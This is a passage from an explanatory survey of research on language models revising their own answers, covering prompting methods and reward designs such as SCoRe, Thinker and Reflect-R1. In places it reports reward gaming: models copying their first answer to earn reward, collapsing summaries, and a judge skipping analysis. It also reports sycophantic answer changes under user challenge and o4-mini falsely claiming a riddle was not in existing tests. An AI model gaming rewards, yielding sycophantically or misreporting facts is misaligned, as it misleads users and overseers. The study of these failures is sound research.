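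| "My teacher told me this answer is wrong. Are you sure?" | 54.4% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 57.3% | −22.9 |

Openly disagreeing with the model did more harm than simply asking a question, and mentioning a PhD did not increase the harm. Laban and colleagues interpret the changes as sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe.

All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so their changes weren't entirely random. GPT-4, for example, changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But it started at 88% accuracy, so it had far more right answers to lose. By the formula from the previous section, revising at those rates lowers accuracy for any model that starts above about 74%, even if every change to a wrong answer corrects it. GPT-4 lost 6.4 points on average, and Claude 1.3 lost 35.1.

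All ten models date from 2023 or earlier, so these numbers can't show how often a current model changes its answer when challenged. The test design is still useful because it challenges right answers as well as wrong ones.

### What did newer tests find?

Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, ran the 2023 designs again on four later models, two of them reasoning models. They used five tasks: making 24 from four given numbers, sorting words, finding a checkmate in one move, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a hard math competition for high-school students. In this test Reflexion had no outside judge, so the model evaluated its own answer. The last column is the researchers' own method, Self-Thought, to which the next part returns. Average accuracy after one round was:

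| Model | First answer | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Self-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 25% | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 36% | 34% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 61% | 55% | 72% |

Self-Refine helped one of the four models, and Reflexion helped none. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, started with much higher accuracy but still lost some of it. DeepSeek-R1's worst result was on the puzzles about making 24, where its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 52.0% with Self-Refine. It fixed a third of its wrong answers but made about 45% of its right ones wrong. The drop is odd because checking an answer takes only a few seconds of arithmetic. It suggests that the prompt to criticize overrode a check the model could easily have done.

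Wan and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they had a reason to want the older ones to look weak. Their test sets are also small, with one AIME question worth 3.3 points, and all four models are now much weaker than the best available. Still, the results are consistent with the 2023 findings, and the models tested are considerably stronger than GPT-3.5.

Softer wording doesn't turn repeated review into a reliable gain either. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, six small and mid-sized models answered the same questions in free text and as multiple choice. The plain version of the prompt says only "Review your previous responses, and provide your final answer." The previous section mentioned the paper's report of early gains in free text, but its accuracy figures hardly show any. Averaging over the six models gives:

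| Questions and format | First answer | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous pronouns, free text | 21.3% | 21.7% |
| Ambiguous pronouns, multiple choice | 36.5% | 38.2% |
| Common misconceptions, free text | 73.3% | 72.6% |
| Common misconceptions, multiple choice | 57.5% | 61.9% |

Free-text answers didn't improve overall, although this format gives a model the most room to improve its answer. Multiple-choice accuracy rose a little, with much of the gain coming from Llama 3.1 8B, which went from 52.6% to 64.2% on misconceptions. Even then, correction could be slow. In one run, the model was asked which church all Mexicans belong to. It first chose a wrong option, then switched to another wrong option for four rounds, and chose the right one (that there is no such church) in the fifth. When it answered the same question in free text, it first named the Roman Catholic Church and withdrew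 the claim in the first round, but such early corrections didn't raise average accuracy.

### Going back to the question

RCoT and Self-Thought did better than prompts that ask a model to criticize its answer. Both methods have the model write its extra text about the question.

RCoT raised ChatGPT's accuracy on all seven math sets that Xue and colleagues tried. Accuracy rose from 79.0% to 82.0% on GSM8K, from 51.3% to 55.5% on AQuA (a set of multiple-choice algebra questions), and from 66.7% to 71.7% on questions about dates. The gains on the other four sets were between 1 and 3 points. For comparison, Xue and colleagues tested the bare instruction "You should double-check your answer." It left accuracy on GSM8K almost unchanged at 79.3% and lowered it on AQuA to 42.7%. When the prompt also included worked examples, the same instruction lowered accuracy on AQuA from 53.3% to 26.3%.

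Part of RCoT's advantage comes from leaving most answers unchanged. Xue and colleagues tested this by keeping the comparison step but telling the model only that its answer was wrong, without the detailed findings. Accuracy was then 80.0% on GSM8K and 52.3% on AQuA. Choosing which answers to revise added about 1 point on each, and naming the mismatch added another 2 to 3.

The model has to compare the two questions condition by condition. When ChatGPT compared them as wholes, it missed important differences. In one example, the original problem was to find how many groups of three could be made from 9 eggs, with 99 bananas and 27 marbles mentioned as a distraction. The reconstructed problem was to make groups from all the items, but ChatGPT judged the two questions to be the same. With whole-question comparison, GSM8K accuracy fell to 74.2%, below the score with no revision.

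RCoT's design also makes it miss some kinds of error. Xue and colleagues sorted 100 of ChatGPT's wrong solutions by hand. In 45 of them, ChatGPT had overlooked a condition, invented one or misread what was asked, and RCoT found the cause in 26 of those. The other 55 contained errors such as bad arithmetic or faulty logic, and RCoT found none of them. If a solution uses every condition correctly but adds up wrong, the reconstructed question will still match the original.

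Better detection would have brought much larger gains. When people wrote the feedback on misread conditions, ChatGPT reached 94.6% on GSM8K, against 82.0% with its own feedback. It reached 86.3% when told only that those solutions were wrong. RCoT used about 1,800 tokens per problem, roughly ten times as many as a single ordinary solution, so a fair comparison would also have to consider using those tokens for fresh attempts.

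Self-Thought has the model write a structured description of the problem, listing its variables, constraints and general type of task. The model then solves the problem again with this description and its earlier answer in view. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 38.8% to 87.8% on the Game of 24 and from 55.0% to 100% on word sorting. Gains this large may not come only from finding mistakes, since the description can also include the expected answer format and a procedure for solving the problem, which give the second attempt better instructions. Reasoning models gained much less, 5 points for o3-mini and 3 for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because they already work out such things before their first answer.

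Both methods cause some breaks, but they fit the result for Llama3-8B in the previous section, where asking the question again did better than a prompt to look for errors.

### When the model can't see what is wrong

In the writing tasks of 2023, judges mostly compared one draft with another. Satisfying strict rules is harder, and Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, tested eight models on this, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. Each model had to supply four trick questions like the pen puzzle. Every question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and couldn't copy or slightly vary an item from existing tests. In half of the sessions the models invented the questions, and in the other half they looked for existing riddles outside those tests.

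Three language models graded the questions, and a question failed if any grader found a fault. The original model then had to explain each failure and write advice to itself before trying again. The graders had already picked out the failures, so this isn't intrinsic self-correction. Questions that passed the first time still counted as passes, so revision couldn't turn a passing question into a failing one.

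The pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, but a second try alone could account for most of that gain. If a new attempt succeeded 23% of the time, like the first, the combined rate would be 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23, or about 41%. The result differs between the two tasks. For invented questions, the same calculation predicts 31%, and the models reached 28.1%. For existing riddles, it predicts 49%, and the models reached 60.2%, so on that task the second attempts were better than the first.

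Weatherhead and colleagues found that a plain retry with no written advice did about as well as two of the three kinds of advice they tested. The third kind, an explanation of the failure, did slightly better on average, but the difference wasn't significant for six of the eight models. Reasoning models gained no more from reflection than the other models did.

When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85.4% of the time. That is about 11 points above the 74.7% that the researchers estimated would occur by chance, given that a few kinds of failure are common. In one session, o4-mini proposed a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. It wrote that the riddle was widely shared but not part of the existing tests, which was false. After the failure, its reflection repeated the rule without checking the riddle against it, and it submitted the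 same riddle again with the same justification.

Agreement between the graders and human checkers was moderate, with a kappa of 0.54 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Grading errors could blur the differences between kinds of advice. A grader that misjudges one version of an item may well misjudge the next, which would inflate the measured repetition.

Rereading can't recover information that isn't in the model's context. A model that answers questions about a long video, for example, usually works from a sample of its frames, which may miss the decisive moment. *Reflect-R1* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary test in which models reconsidered their answers over several turns without looking at anything new. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that handles images and video, fell from 48.59% to 41.96% on LongVideoBench, a long-video benchmark. It also fell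 on a second benchmark, VideoMME, and models that other groups had trained specifically for visual reasoning generally lost accuracy too.

Chen and colleagues blame the lack of fresh evidence. That is plausible, but this test can't establish it because it never had the same model reconsider with new frames. Their own system does fetch new frames. It answers once from the whole video, answers again from only the retrieved frames, and then searches the video once more before giving a final answer. Revision raised its accuracy by 2.82 points on LongVideoBench and 1.41 on VideoMME. But the system had also been trained for exactly this procedure, so the gains can't be attributed to the new frames alone.

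## How are models trained to answer, rethink and answer again?

Prompting a model to revise its answers often lowers accuracy because the model changes more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Training can change how often each happens. During training, a program can check revisions against the correct answers and reward the ones that help, but afterwards the model has to revise without those answers. The main design choice is which parts of a response to reward, because a model can often earn a reward without learning to correct anything.

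### Why examples of good corrections aren't enough

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried it with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems. Before this training, the model got 52.6% right on its first attempt and 41.4% after a prompt to correct itself.

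The researchers had the model answer and revise many problems, and kept only the cases where it turned a wrong answer into a right one. After three rounds of training on these cases, revision still lowered accuracy, from 55.4% to 41.2%. Every example started with a wrong answer, so none showed a right answer being kept. Adding examples where both answers were right prevented most of the changes from right to wrong, but also about half of the changes from wrong to right, and revision then raised accuracy from 53.6% to 54.0%.

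They also paired wrong solutions with right solutions to the same problems, and revision then gained 1.8 points. When they added pairs of right solutions to this set, the model corrected no wrong answers and made no right answers wrong.

Such examples also go out of date, because they contain mistakes that the model made before training, and the trained model makes different ones. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the old mistakes and worse at correcting its own new ones. The same thing happened in programming, where training on pairs raised a model's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but the trained model's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3% when it revised its own programs.

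Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model always revises its own current answers. But when Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded a right second answer, both answers improved and the gap between them didn't grow. A model can earn this reward by correcting a wrong answer, or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Both strategies can work equally well on the training problems, and the model learned to repeat its first answer.

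### SCoRe: a bonus for improving

In response, Kumar and colleagues developed SCoRe, in which the model attempts each problem twice. After the first attempt, the program adds a message that starts "There might be an error in the solution above" and asks for a corrected solution. The message is the same whether the first answer is right or wrong. The model then writes a second solution with the first one in its context, and the program scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

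In the first stage of training, only the second answer earns a reward. A strong penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The main way for the model to increase its reward is therefore to write a better second answer.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement. With r₁ and r₂ for the scores of the two answers, the second attempt earns:

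r₂ + 10 × (r₂ − r₁)

Leaving aside a small penalty for drifting from the original model, the possible rewards are:

| First answer → second answer | Reward for the first attempt | Reward for the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong → right | 0 | 11 |
| Right → right | 1 | 1 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −10 |

If the program added the two rewards and credited the sum to both attempts, correcting a wrong first answer would earn 11, while giving two right answers would earn only 2. Training would then favor getting the first answer wrong and fixing it. SCoRe avoids this by crediting each attempt with only its own reward.

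On 500 test problems from MATH, SCoRe's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 64.4% between the attempts. Kumar and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the improvement bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning in the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
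| Reward for a single attempt only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

The gain of 4.4 points is the net result of 29 answers that changed from wrong to right and 7 that changed from right to wrong. McNemar's formula gives 12.25 for these counts, far above the cut-off of 3.84, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain.

SCoRe helped mainly by making the model less likely to change right answers to wrong ones. The original model changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected just under 10% of its wrong answers. After SCoRe, those figures were 2.3% and 14.5%. Kumar and colleagues report that self-correction improved by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of 4.4. Of those 15.6 points, 14.4 came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones.

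The last row of the table gives a stricter comparison. A model trained in the ordinary way to give a single answer was right 61.8% of the time without revision. SCoRe's second answer scored 2.6 points higher, which is 13 more correct answers out of 500, but it required two attempts.

The result was better in programming. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short programming tasks and tested it on another, HumanEval. The trained model's accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second, while the original model's rose from 53.7% to 56.7%. They trained the models to revise only once. When they let the model trained on MATH make ten attempts, its accuracy rose slightly after the second and then leveled off.

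### VL-Rethinker: learning from forced second looks

SCoRe's model still needs a prompt to revise its answer. In *VL-Rethinker*, Wang and colleagues wanted a model that would rethink without one. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO.

GRPO learns only from questions whose responses earn different rewards. For the largest model, the share of such questions fell from about 40% to below 20% early in training. To compensate, Wang and colleagues stored earlier responses with nonzero advantages and reused them, favoring those with the largest advantages, positive or negative. Accuracy improved, but the model still didn't reliably check its own work.

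They then added forced rethinking, which works as follows:

1. The model writes eight complete responses to a question.
2. The program appends a trigger to some of them. The three triggers are "Wait, does it seem right?", "Wait, there might be a mistake" and "Wait, let's double check".
3. The model continues from the trigger and reaches a final answer.
4. The program discards the continuation if this answer is wrong. It keeps at most two successful ones per question.
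5. Alongside the reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the successful texts.

The prompt also tells the model to question and check its reasoning regularly. At test time no program inserts any text, so the model rethinks only when it writes a rethinking passage itself.

The filter checks only the final answer. It keeps responses that were right all along and those that the model corrected, so the model trains on examples of both. It also keeps responses in which the model checked its work poorly but still ended with the right answer. If the model changes a right answer to a wrong one after a trigger, the filter discards the response, whereas SCoRe would give the second attempt a reward of −10.

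To test whether the training was necessary, Wang and colleagues took the 7-billion-parameter model from before forced-rethinking training and made it rethink every answer at test time. This helped on every benchmark, although the model sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones. On MathVision, a set of math problems with images, rethinking raised accuracy from 29.8% by about 0.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 2.49%. The model trained with forced rethinking scored about 2.5 points above the same baseline, a relative gain of 8.46%.

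The benefit varied across benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Without forced rethinking | With forced rethinking |
|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 29.8% | 32.3% |
| MathVista | 72.4% | 74.9% |
| MathVerse | 53.2% | 54.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | 40.9% | 41.7% |
| EMMA | 29.5% | 29.7% |

The first three are math benchmarks, and the other two cover several subjects. On MathVision, forced rethinking contributed less than the changes to GRPO did. Plain GRPO reached 26.0%, and leaving out the useless questions and reusing old responses raised that to 29.8%.

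The trained model chose to rethink much more often on some benchmarks than on others. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned when rethinking is useful. They may be right, but a varying rate doesn't show that the model chose the right questions to rethink. The gain may also come partly from better first reasoning, since the extra training texts contained complete solutions. Testing the trained model with rethinking suppressed would help separate the effect of better first reasoning from that of rethinking.

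### Thinker: a separate reward for each stage

In both SCoRe's second attempt and a rethought response, a single score covers a lot of text. If a model checks its work badly, tries three useless approaches and then finds the answer, the reward makes all of that more likely. Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Thinker*, split the work into four stages of one conversation and rewarded each stage separately:

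- Fast answer: the model has 1,000 tokens to solve the problem, and earns 1 if its answer is right.
- Verification: the model has 6,000 tokens to decide whether the fast answer is correct. It earns a reward for a correct "yes" or "no".
- Slow thinking: a message tells the model that its initial answer is incorrect and asks for another solution. The model has 6,000 tokens and earns 1 for a right answer.
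- Summary: a message tells the model that its slow answer is correct, repeats the question and asks for a short solution. The model has 1,000 tokens.

No stage is rewarded for what happens in a later one. The fast answer gets no reward if slow thinking later corrects it, and verification is not rewarded for a good fast answer.

If every correct verification earned the same reward, a model whose fast answers are right only a quarter of the time could do well by always answering "no". To prevent this, a correct "yes" earns 1 − p and a correct "no" earns p, where p is the recent accuracy of fast answers. A model that always answers "yes" then earns 1 − p on a fraction p of the questions, for an average of p(1 − p), and one that always answers "no" earns the same average. With p at 25%, each strategy earns about 0.19 per question, while perfect verification earns twice that.

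The summary stage is meant to improve future fast answers. Its reward has two parts. The first is 1 if the summary reaches the same answer as the slow solution. The second is 0.001 times the log of the probability that the model would write this summary in reply to the original question. A bare answer with no working scores badly on the second part because the model would rarely give one at the fast stage. The model still sometimes collapsed into writing very short summaries, so Chung and colleagues set the reward to zero for any summary under 300 tokens.

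The stages run differently in training and in use. In training, the program checks the fast answer and ends the exercise if it is right. If it is wrong, the model moves on to slow thinking, and then to the summary only if the slow answer is right. In use, the model's own "yes" or "no" determines whether it does slow thinking, and there is no summary.

The message that the initial answer is incorrect is always true in training, but in use it's false whenever the model wrongly rejects a right answer. The model hasn't been trained on that situation, and the message makes it more likely to change the answer.

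Chung and colleagues trained two small models with 1.5 billion parameters each. One was Qwen2.5, and the other was a version that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They trained each model on the four stages and, for comparison, in the ordinary way with one answer and one reward. These are the averages over eight benchmarks, mostly of math:

| Model | Ordinary training | Thinker, fast answer | Thinker, final answer |
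|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 24.9% | 26.8% | 27.9% |
| Reasoning version | 45.9% | 37.6% | 49.8% |

Most of Qwen2.5's improvement was already present in the fast answer. Verification and slow thinking added only 1.1 points on average, and they lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 26.4% to 23.7%. The later stages helped the reasoning version much more, adding about 12 points. Its fast answers scored well below what ordinary training achieved with up to 8,000 tokens.

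A good final answer also depended on a reasonable first one. Chung and colleagues had earlier versions of the reasoning model write the fast answer, then had the fully trained model complete the remaining steps. Final accuracy fell from 49.8% to 36.3% when the untrained version wrote the fast answers, but only to 49.2% when a version trained for 200 steps wrote them, even though that version was right just 28.9% of the time.

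Leaving out the summary stage lowered Qwen2.5's fast accuracy from 26.8% to 24.8% and barely changed its final accuracy, according to the paper's main text. An appendix table swaps the labels for the two scores, probably by mistake.

The grading rule can have side effects on a model's behavior. Models trained on the four stages used fewer words like "wait" and "alternatively", but their responses were longer. Much of the extra length came from verification, where the model checked an answer, approved it, and then checked it again. The grader scored only the last verdict, so the model could keep checking until it ran out of tokens.

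### VideoAuto-R1: rewarding both answers in one response

VideoAuto-R1, the video question-answering system described earlier, uses the answer-think-answer template. The model is prompted to put each answer in a box, and to repeat the first answer in the second box if it still seems right. If the model can't answer without reasoning, it should fill the first box with the sentence "Let's analyze the problem step by step", which Liu and colleagues call the fallback.

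The prompt was enough to get the model to use the format, so training began directly with GRPO. In an early experiment, Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model on written examples of video reasoning. Accuracy on the VideoMME benchmark fell from 66.0% to 60.1%, and later reinforcement learning raised it only to 61.7%. They blame the quality of the examples.

The reward for a response is:

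R = 0.9 × R₁ + 1.1 × R₂ + R_format + 0.3 × R_fallback

R₁ and R₂ are the scores of the two boxed answers. On ordinary questions, each score is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. R_format is 1 if the response has exactly two boxes with one block of reasoning between them, and 0 otherwise. R_fallback is 1 if the first box contains the fallback and the second answer is right.

Take the pen question from earlier. A model writes 60 cents in the first box, works out during its reasoning that the total would be 3.20 dollars, and writes 30 cents in the second. The first answer earns 0, the second earns 1.1 and the format earns 1, for a total of 2.1. All the possible outcomes for a response in the correct format are:

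| First box | Second box | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, or fallback | Wrong | 1.0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 2.1 |
| Fallback | Right | 2.4 |
| Right | Right | 3.0 |

Under GRPO, the effect of this reward depends on the other responses in the group. VideoAuto-R1 uses groups of 16, but a group of four is enough for an example. If the other three responses earn 1.0, 2.4 and 3.0, the average is 2.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.73, so the corrected response gets an advantage of −0.03. Training barely changes the probability of that response and favors the one that was right from the start. If the other three had each given two wrong answers, the corrected response would get an advantage of about +1.7. The model therefore learns most from corrections on questions it usually gets wrong.

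The unequal weights give a model more reward for correcting a wrong answer than for spoiling a right one. With weights of 1 and 1, both changes would earn the same reward. With 0.9 and 1.1, the correction earns 0.2 more. That difference is tiny next to SCoRe's bonus, but a model that spoils a right answer still loses much of its reward here, earning 1.9 instead of the 3.0 it would earn by keeping the answer.

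The fallback bonus changes when guessing is the better choice. If an immediate guess has chance g of being right, the final answer has chance f, and guessing doesn't affect f, then a guess adds 0.9g to the expected reward and the fallback adds 0.3f. Guessing is therefore better when g is more than a third of f. On a question with four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so the fallback is better only if the final answer has more than a 75% chance of being right. On an open math question, where a blind guess is almost never right, the fallback is nearly always better.

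Liu and colleagues tested the weights and the fallback bonus on four benchmarks. In MVP, the model answers the same question about two similar videos and gets credit only if both answers are right. Charades-STA measures how well the model locates an event in time.

| Weights (first : second) | Fallback bonus | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MVP | Charades-STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | No | 66.1 | 56.1 | 38.3 | 58.3 |
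| 0.9 : 1.1 | No | 66.0 | 56.4 | 37.2 | 59.1 |
| 0.9 : 1.1 | Yes | 67.3 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 60.0 |
| 0.8 : 1.2 | No | 65.8 | 56.9 | 38.1 | 58.7 |
| 0.8 : 1.2 | Yes | 66.3 | 57.9 | 38.8 | 59.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a larger weight on the second answer works better than equal weights, but the evidence is weak. Without the fallback bonus, moving from 1 : 1 to 0.9 : 1.1 improved two scores and lowered two, and the average over the four stayed at 54.7. Adding the fallback bonus to the 0.9 : 1.1 weights raised every score, by 1.6 points on average. They didn't try the bonus with equal weights, so the unequal weights may not be needed.

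### When should the model stop after its first answer?

VideoAuto-R1's model always learns the full format, but in use it often doesn't have to finish it. Software outside the model pauses after the first box and calculates a confidence score from the probabilities of the L tokens in it:

s = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token of the answer, p₂ to the second, and so on. If s is at least log 0.97, the software accepts the answer and stops. Otherwise the model goes on to reason and answer again. The fallback always gets a score low enough to make the model continue.

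Averaging the logs is the same as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, so an answer doesn't score lower just because it has more tokens. If the answer "60 cents" consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, their geometric mean is about 0.94, and the model continues. If the second probability were 0.96, the mean would be about 0.975, and the model would keep the wrong answer.

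In one of the paper's examples, a number x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1.5 and 4.5, and the model has to find the chance that x is below 3.5, given that it is below 4. The model first chose option D, 0.75, with a confidence of 0.92. That confidence was under the threshold, so the model went on to divide 2 by 2.5, got 0.8 and correctly changed its answer to option C.

The threshold controls how often the model reasons before giving a second answer. On VideoMMMU, whose questions draw on educational videos and often require calculation, raising it from 0.86 to 0.98 increased the share of questions on which the model reasoned from 29% to 55%, and accuracy from 57.5% to 58.7%. On VideoMME, which mostly tests visual perception, the share also rose but accuracy barely changed. Liu and colleagues chose 0.97 using a small set of separate questions and kept it for all the question-answering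 benchmarks. For locating events in time, the second answer scored no better than the first, so they always stopped the model after the first answer.

The rule rarely misses a useful correction. When the first answer to a VideoMMMU question was wrong and the second would be right, the model went on to reason 94% of the time. On two benchmarks that depend more on perception, it always did. The rule is less good at avoiding unnecessary reasoning. The model reasoned on 51% of VideoMMMU's questions for a net gain of about 4 points, so most of that reasoning didn't turn a wrong answer into a right one. Responses still averaged only 44 tokens across the benchmarks, against 149 for a model that Liu and colleagues trained to reason every time.

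They also tried training a model to decide whether to think. They labeled each training question by whether reasoning had helped over eight attempts, and used about equal numbers of each kind. The model learned to skip reasoning on most questions, thinking on 1% of VideoMME's and 31% of VideoMMMU's. A fixed rule outside the model can't learn to skip reasoning in this way, and a user can change its threshold without retraining. But nothing in the reward makes the model's probabilities match its accuracy, so a model that becomes overconfident during training will stop too early. Liu and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

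### A second look with a list of things to check

The designs so far train a model to answer questions. A reward model instead judges other models' responses, and its verdicts can serve as rewards in their training. Reward models often miss small errors in otherwise well-written responses. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to compare two responses in two turns, a method they call "branch-and-rethink".

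In the first turn, the model picks one to three criteria from a fixed list, such as factual accuracy, logical reasoning and safety. It then lists specific problems in each response under those criteria. In the second turn, it rereads the two responses using this list of problems and some priorities for the type of task, such as putting correctness before presentation for a factual question. It then names the better response.

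The second turn is closer to a planned check than to SCoRe's second attempt, which revises an answer, because the first turn contains no verdict to revise. The method is relevant to rethinking because Jiao and colleagues could test whether the plan matters.

The reward is 0 for a correct verdict, −10 for a wrong one and −100 for a response in the wrong format, and both turns receive the same reward. Jiao and colleagues also tried a separate reward for the first turn, based on how much it helped the second, but this nearly doubled the computation and made training unstable. Without the format penalty, the model skipped the analysis and just gave a verdict.

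They trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tested them on three benchmarks of human preferences. The larger one agreed with the human choice 84.2% of the time on average. Removing the second turn lowered its score by 3.7 points on one benchmark. In another version, they kept both turns but replaced the choice of criteria with a general request to evaluate the responses again, which lowered scores by up to 2.8 points. Both versions still involved a judgment by the same kind of model with the same training data, so the particular questions that guide the second look seem to matter. This fits the results for RCoT, where naming the mismatch also helped.

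Jiao and colleagues trained versions with one, two, three and four turns, and accuracy peaked at two on all three benchmarks. They suggest that with further checks the model starts to find errors that aren't there. Even the two-turn judge, with 8 billion parameters, was slow. It took 9.5 seconds per comparison on two high-end chips, while judges that give only a score took a quarter of a second or less. But it was more accurate and slightly faster than a model four times its size that wrote one long critique.

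### What the designs share and where they differ

All five designs need questions with known answers, or known preferences, during training. None needs them in use. Beyond that, they disagree about how to treat the first answer and what should start the rethink:

| Design | Reward for the first answer | Treatment of a break in training | What starts the rethink in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | Only in the second stage | Second attempt earns −10 | The same message every time |
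| VL-Rethinker | No separate reward | Program discards it after a trigger | The model's own wording |
| Thinker | Yes | Can't happen | The model's verdict of "no" |
| VideoAuto-R1 | Yes, with a weight of 0.9 | Response loses 1.1 | A confidence score below 0.97 |
| Branch-and-rethink | No first verdict | Doesn't apply | Always has a second turn |

For a user who will run the rethink step on every question, the most important difference is how the methods treat breaks. SCoRe and VideoAuto-R1 let the model change right answers during training and penalize it for doing so. Thinker's model never enters slow thinking with a right answer in training, so in use it relies entirely on verification to protect right answers. That can work if verification is good, but if verification rejects a right answer, the model is then instructed to abandon it.

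A model can also rethink only during training. *Cog-Rethinker* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts with problems that a model fails at every attempt. The model tries each one again by breaking it into smaller problems, with a similar solved problem as a guide. If every attempt still fails, it tries to revise its earlier wrong solution. The method pairs the successful solutions with the ordinary prompt, as if the model had found them directly, and trains the model on them with supervised fine-tuning. In use, the model gets only the ordinary prompt, with no request to revise, so any benefit has to appear in its first answer.

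## Why can training a model to revise weaken its first answer?

A model that answers twice uses the same parameters for both answers, so training that improves one can harm the other. Sometimes the model learns to repeat its initial answer as its final answer, and the rethink step adds nothing. Reflect-R1, the long-video system from Chen and colleagues, targets this problem. In other cases the model learns to rely on the revision to fix mistakes, and its initial answer stops improving, which is the problem CoFIRE, from Lin and colleagues, targets. Both train Qwen2.5-VL-7B and let it search a video for new frames before it revises.

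### Copying the first answer

A model can learn to repeat its first answer because doing so often earns the full reward, as in the early SCoRe experiments. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same behavior in a model that writes code to reproduce a chart. After ordinary training on single answers, more than 80% of its second attempts repeated the first.

Reflect-R1's three stages put an independent check between the initial and final answers:

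1. Intuition: the model answers from the whole video, after at least one search for relevant frames.
2. Blind verification: the model answers from the retrieved frames alone, without seeing its initial answer, and may reply "I don't know."
3. Arbitration: the model sees the video, the retrieved frames and both answers. It must search again before its final answer, even if the two agree.

Each stage has its own reward rule, in addition to a reward for correct formatting:

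| Stage | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuition | 1 | 0 | No special rule |
| Blind verification | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Arbitration | 1 | −1 if either earlier answer was right, otherwise 0 | No special rule |

Under the verification rule, a guess with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, so guessing beats the neutral score for "I don't know" only if p is above one half. In one example, the question is what a man takes out of a blue box, but the retrieved frame shows the box closed. A model trained without the neutral score wrote that it couldn't tell, then guessed anyway. The arbitration rule penalizes breaks, as well as copying a wrong initial answer when verification had found the right one.

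These rules weren't enough when Chen and colleagues trained all three stages at once. On LongVideoBench, initial accuracy was 61.2% and final accuracy 61.8%, so arbitration was doing little more than copying the initial answer. They argue that the initial answers were changing too fast for the model to learn how to correct them. Their solution is to keep the initial answers stable while the model learns to arbitrate, then train all the stages together.

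They also calculate GRPO's advantages separately for each stage, so that high rewards in the easier stage don't lower the advantages in the harder one. Suppose that in a group of four attempts, all four initial answers are right, while blind verification produces one "I don't know" and three wrong guesses. If all eight rewards were pooled, the average would be 0.125. Each initial answer would get an advantage of about +0.94, and the "I don't know" would get about −0.13, although it was the best of the four verifications. With separate averages, the initial answers get zero, the "I don't know" gets about +1.7 and each wrong guess gets about −0.6.

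The full method's gains from revision, 2.82 points on LongVideoBench and 1.41 on VideoMME, look less impressive beside the LongVideoBench results for other versions of the training:

| Training | Initial accuracy | Final accuracy | Reflection gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.7% | 62.5% | +2.8 |
| All stages trained at once | 61.2% | 61.8% | +0.6 |
| No separate advantages | 62.1% | 61.4% | −0.7 |
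| No penalty in arbitration | 61.8% | 61.3% | −0.5 |
| No neutral score for "I don't know" | 59.2% | 60.8% | +1.6 |
| No blind verification | 59.1% | 55.9% | −3.2 |

Reflect-R1 largely stopped the copying, and the full method's reflection gain is 2.2 points larger than that of training all stages at once. However, only 0.7 of those points come from a better final answer, while the other 1.5 come from a worse initial answer. On VideoMME, the trained model's initial accuracy was 60.28%, slightly below the original Qwen model's 60.96%.

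### How much is a right first answer worth?

Lin and colleagues use the fix rate r and break rate d to explain why a first answer may stop improving. By the earlier formula, final accuracy is r + (1 − r − d)a, where a is initial accuracy. If the reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise, a right first answer therefore raises the expected reward by only 1 − r − d compared with a wrong one.

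With r = 0.2 and d = 0.1, a right initial answer is worth 0.7, but if r rises to 0.6, that value falls to 0.3. The model therefore gains less from getting its initial answer right as it gets better at fixing mistakes.

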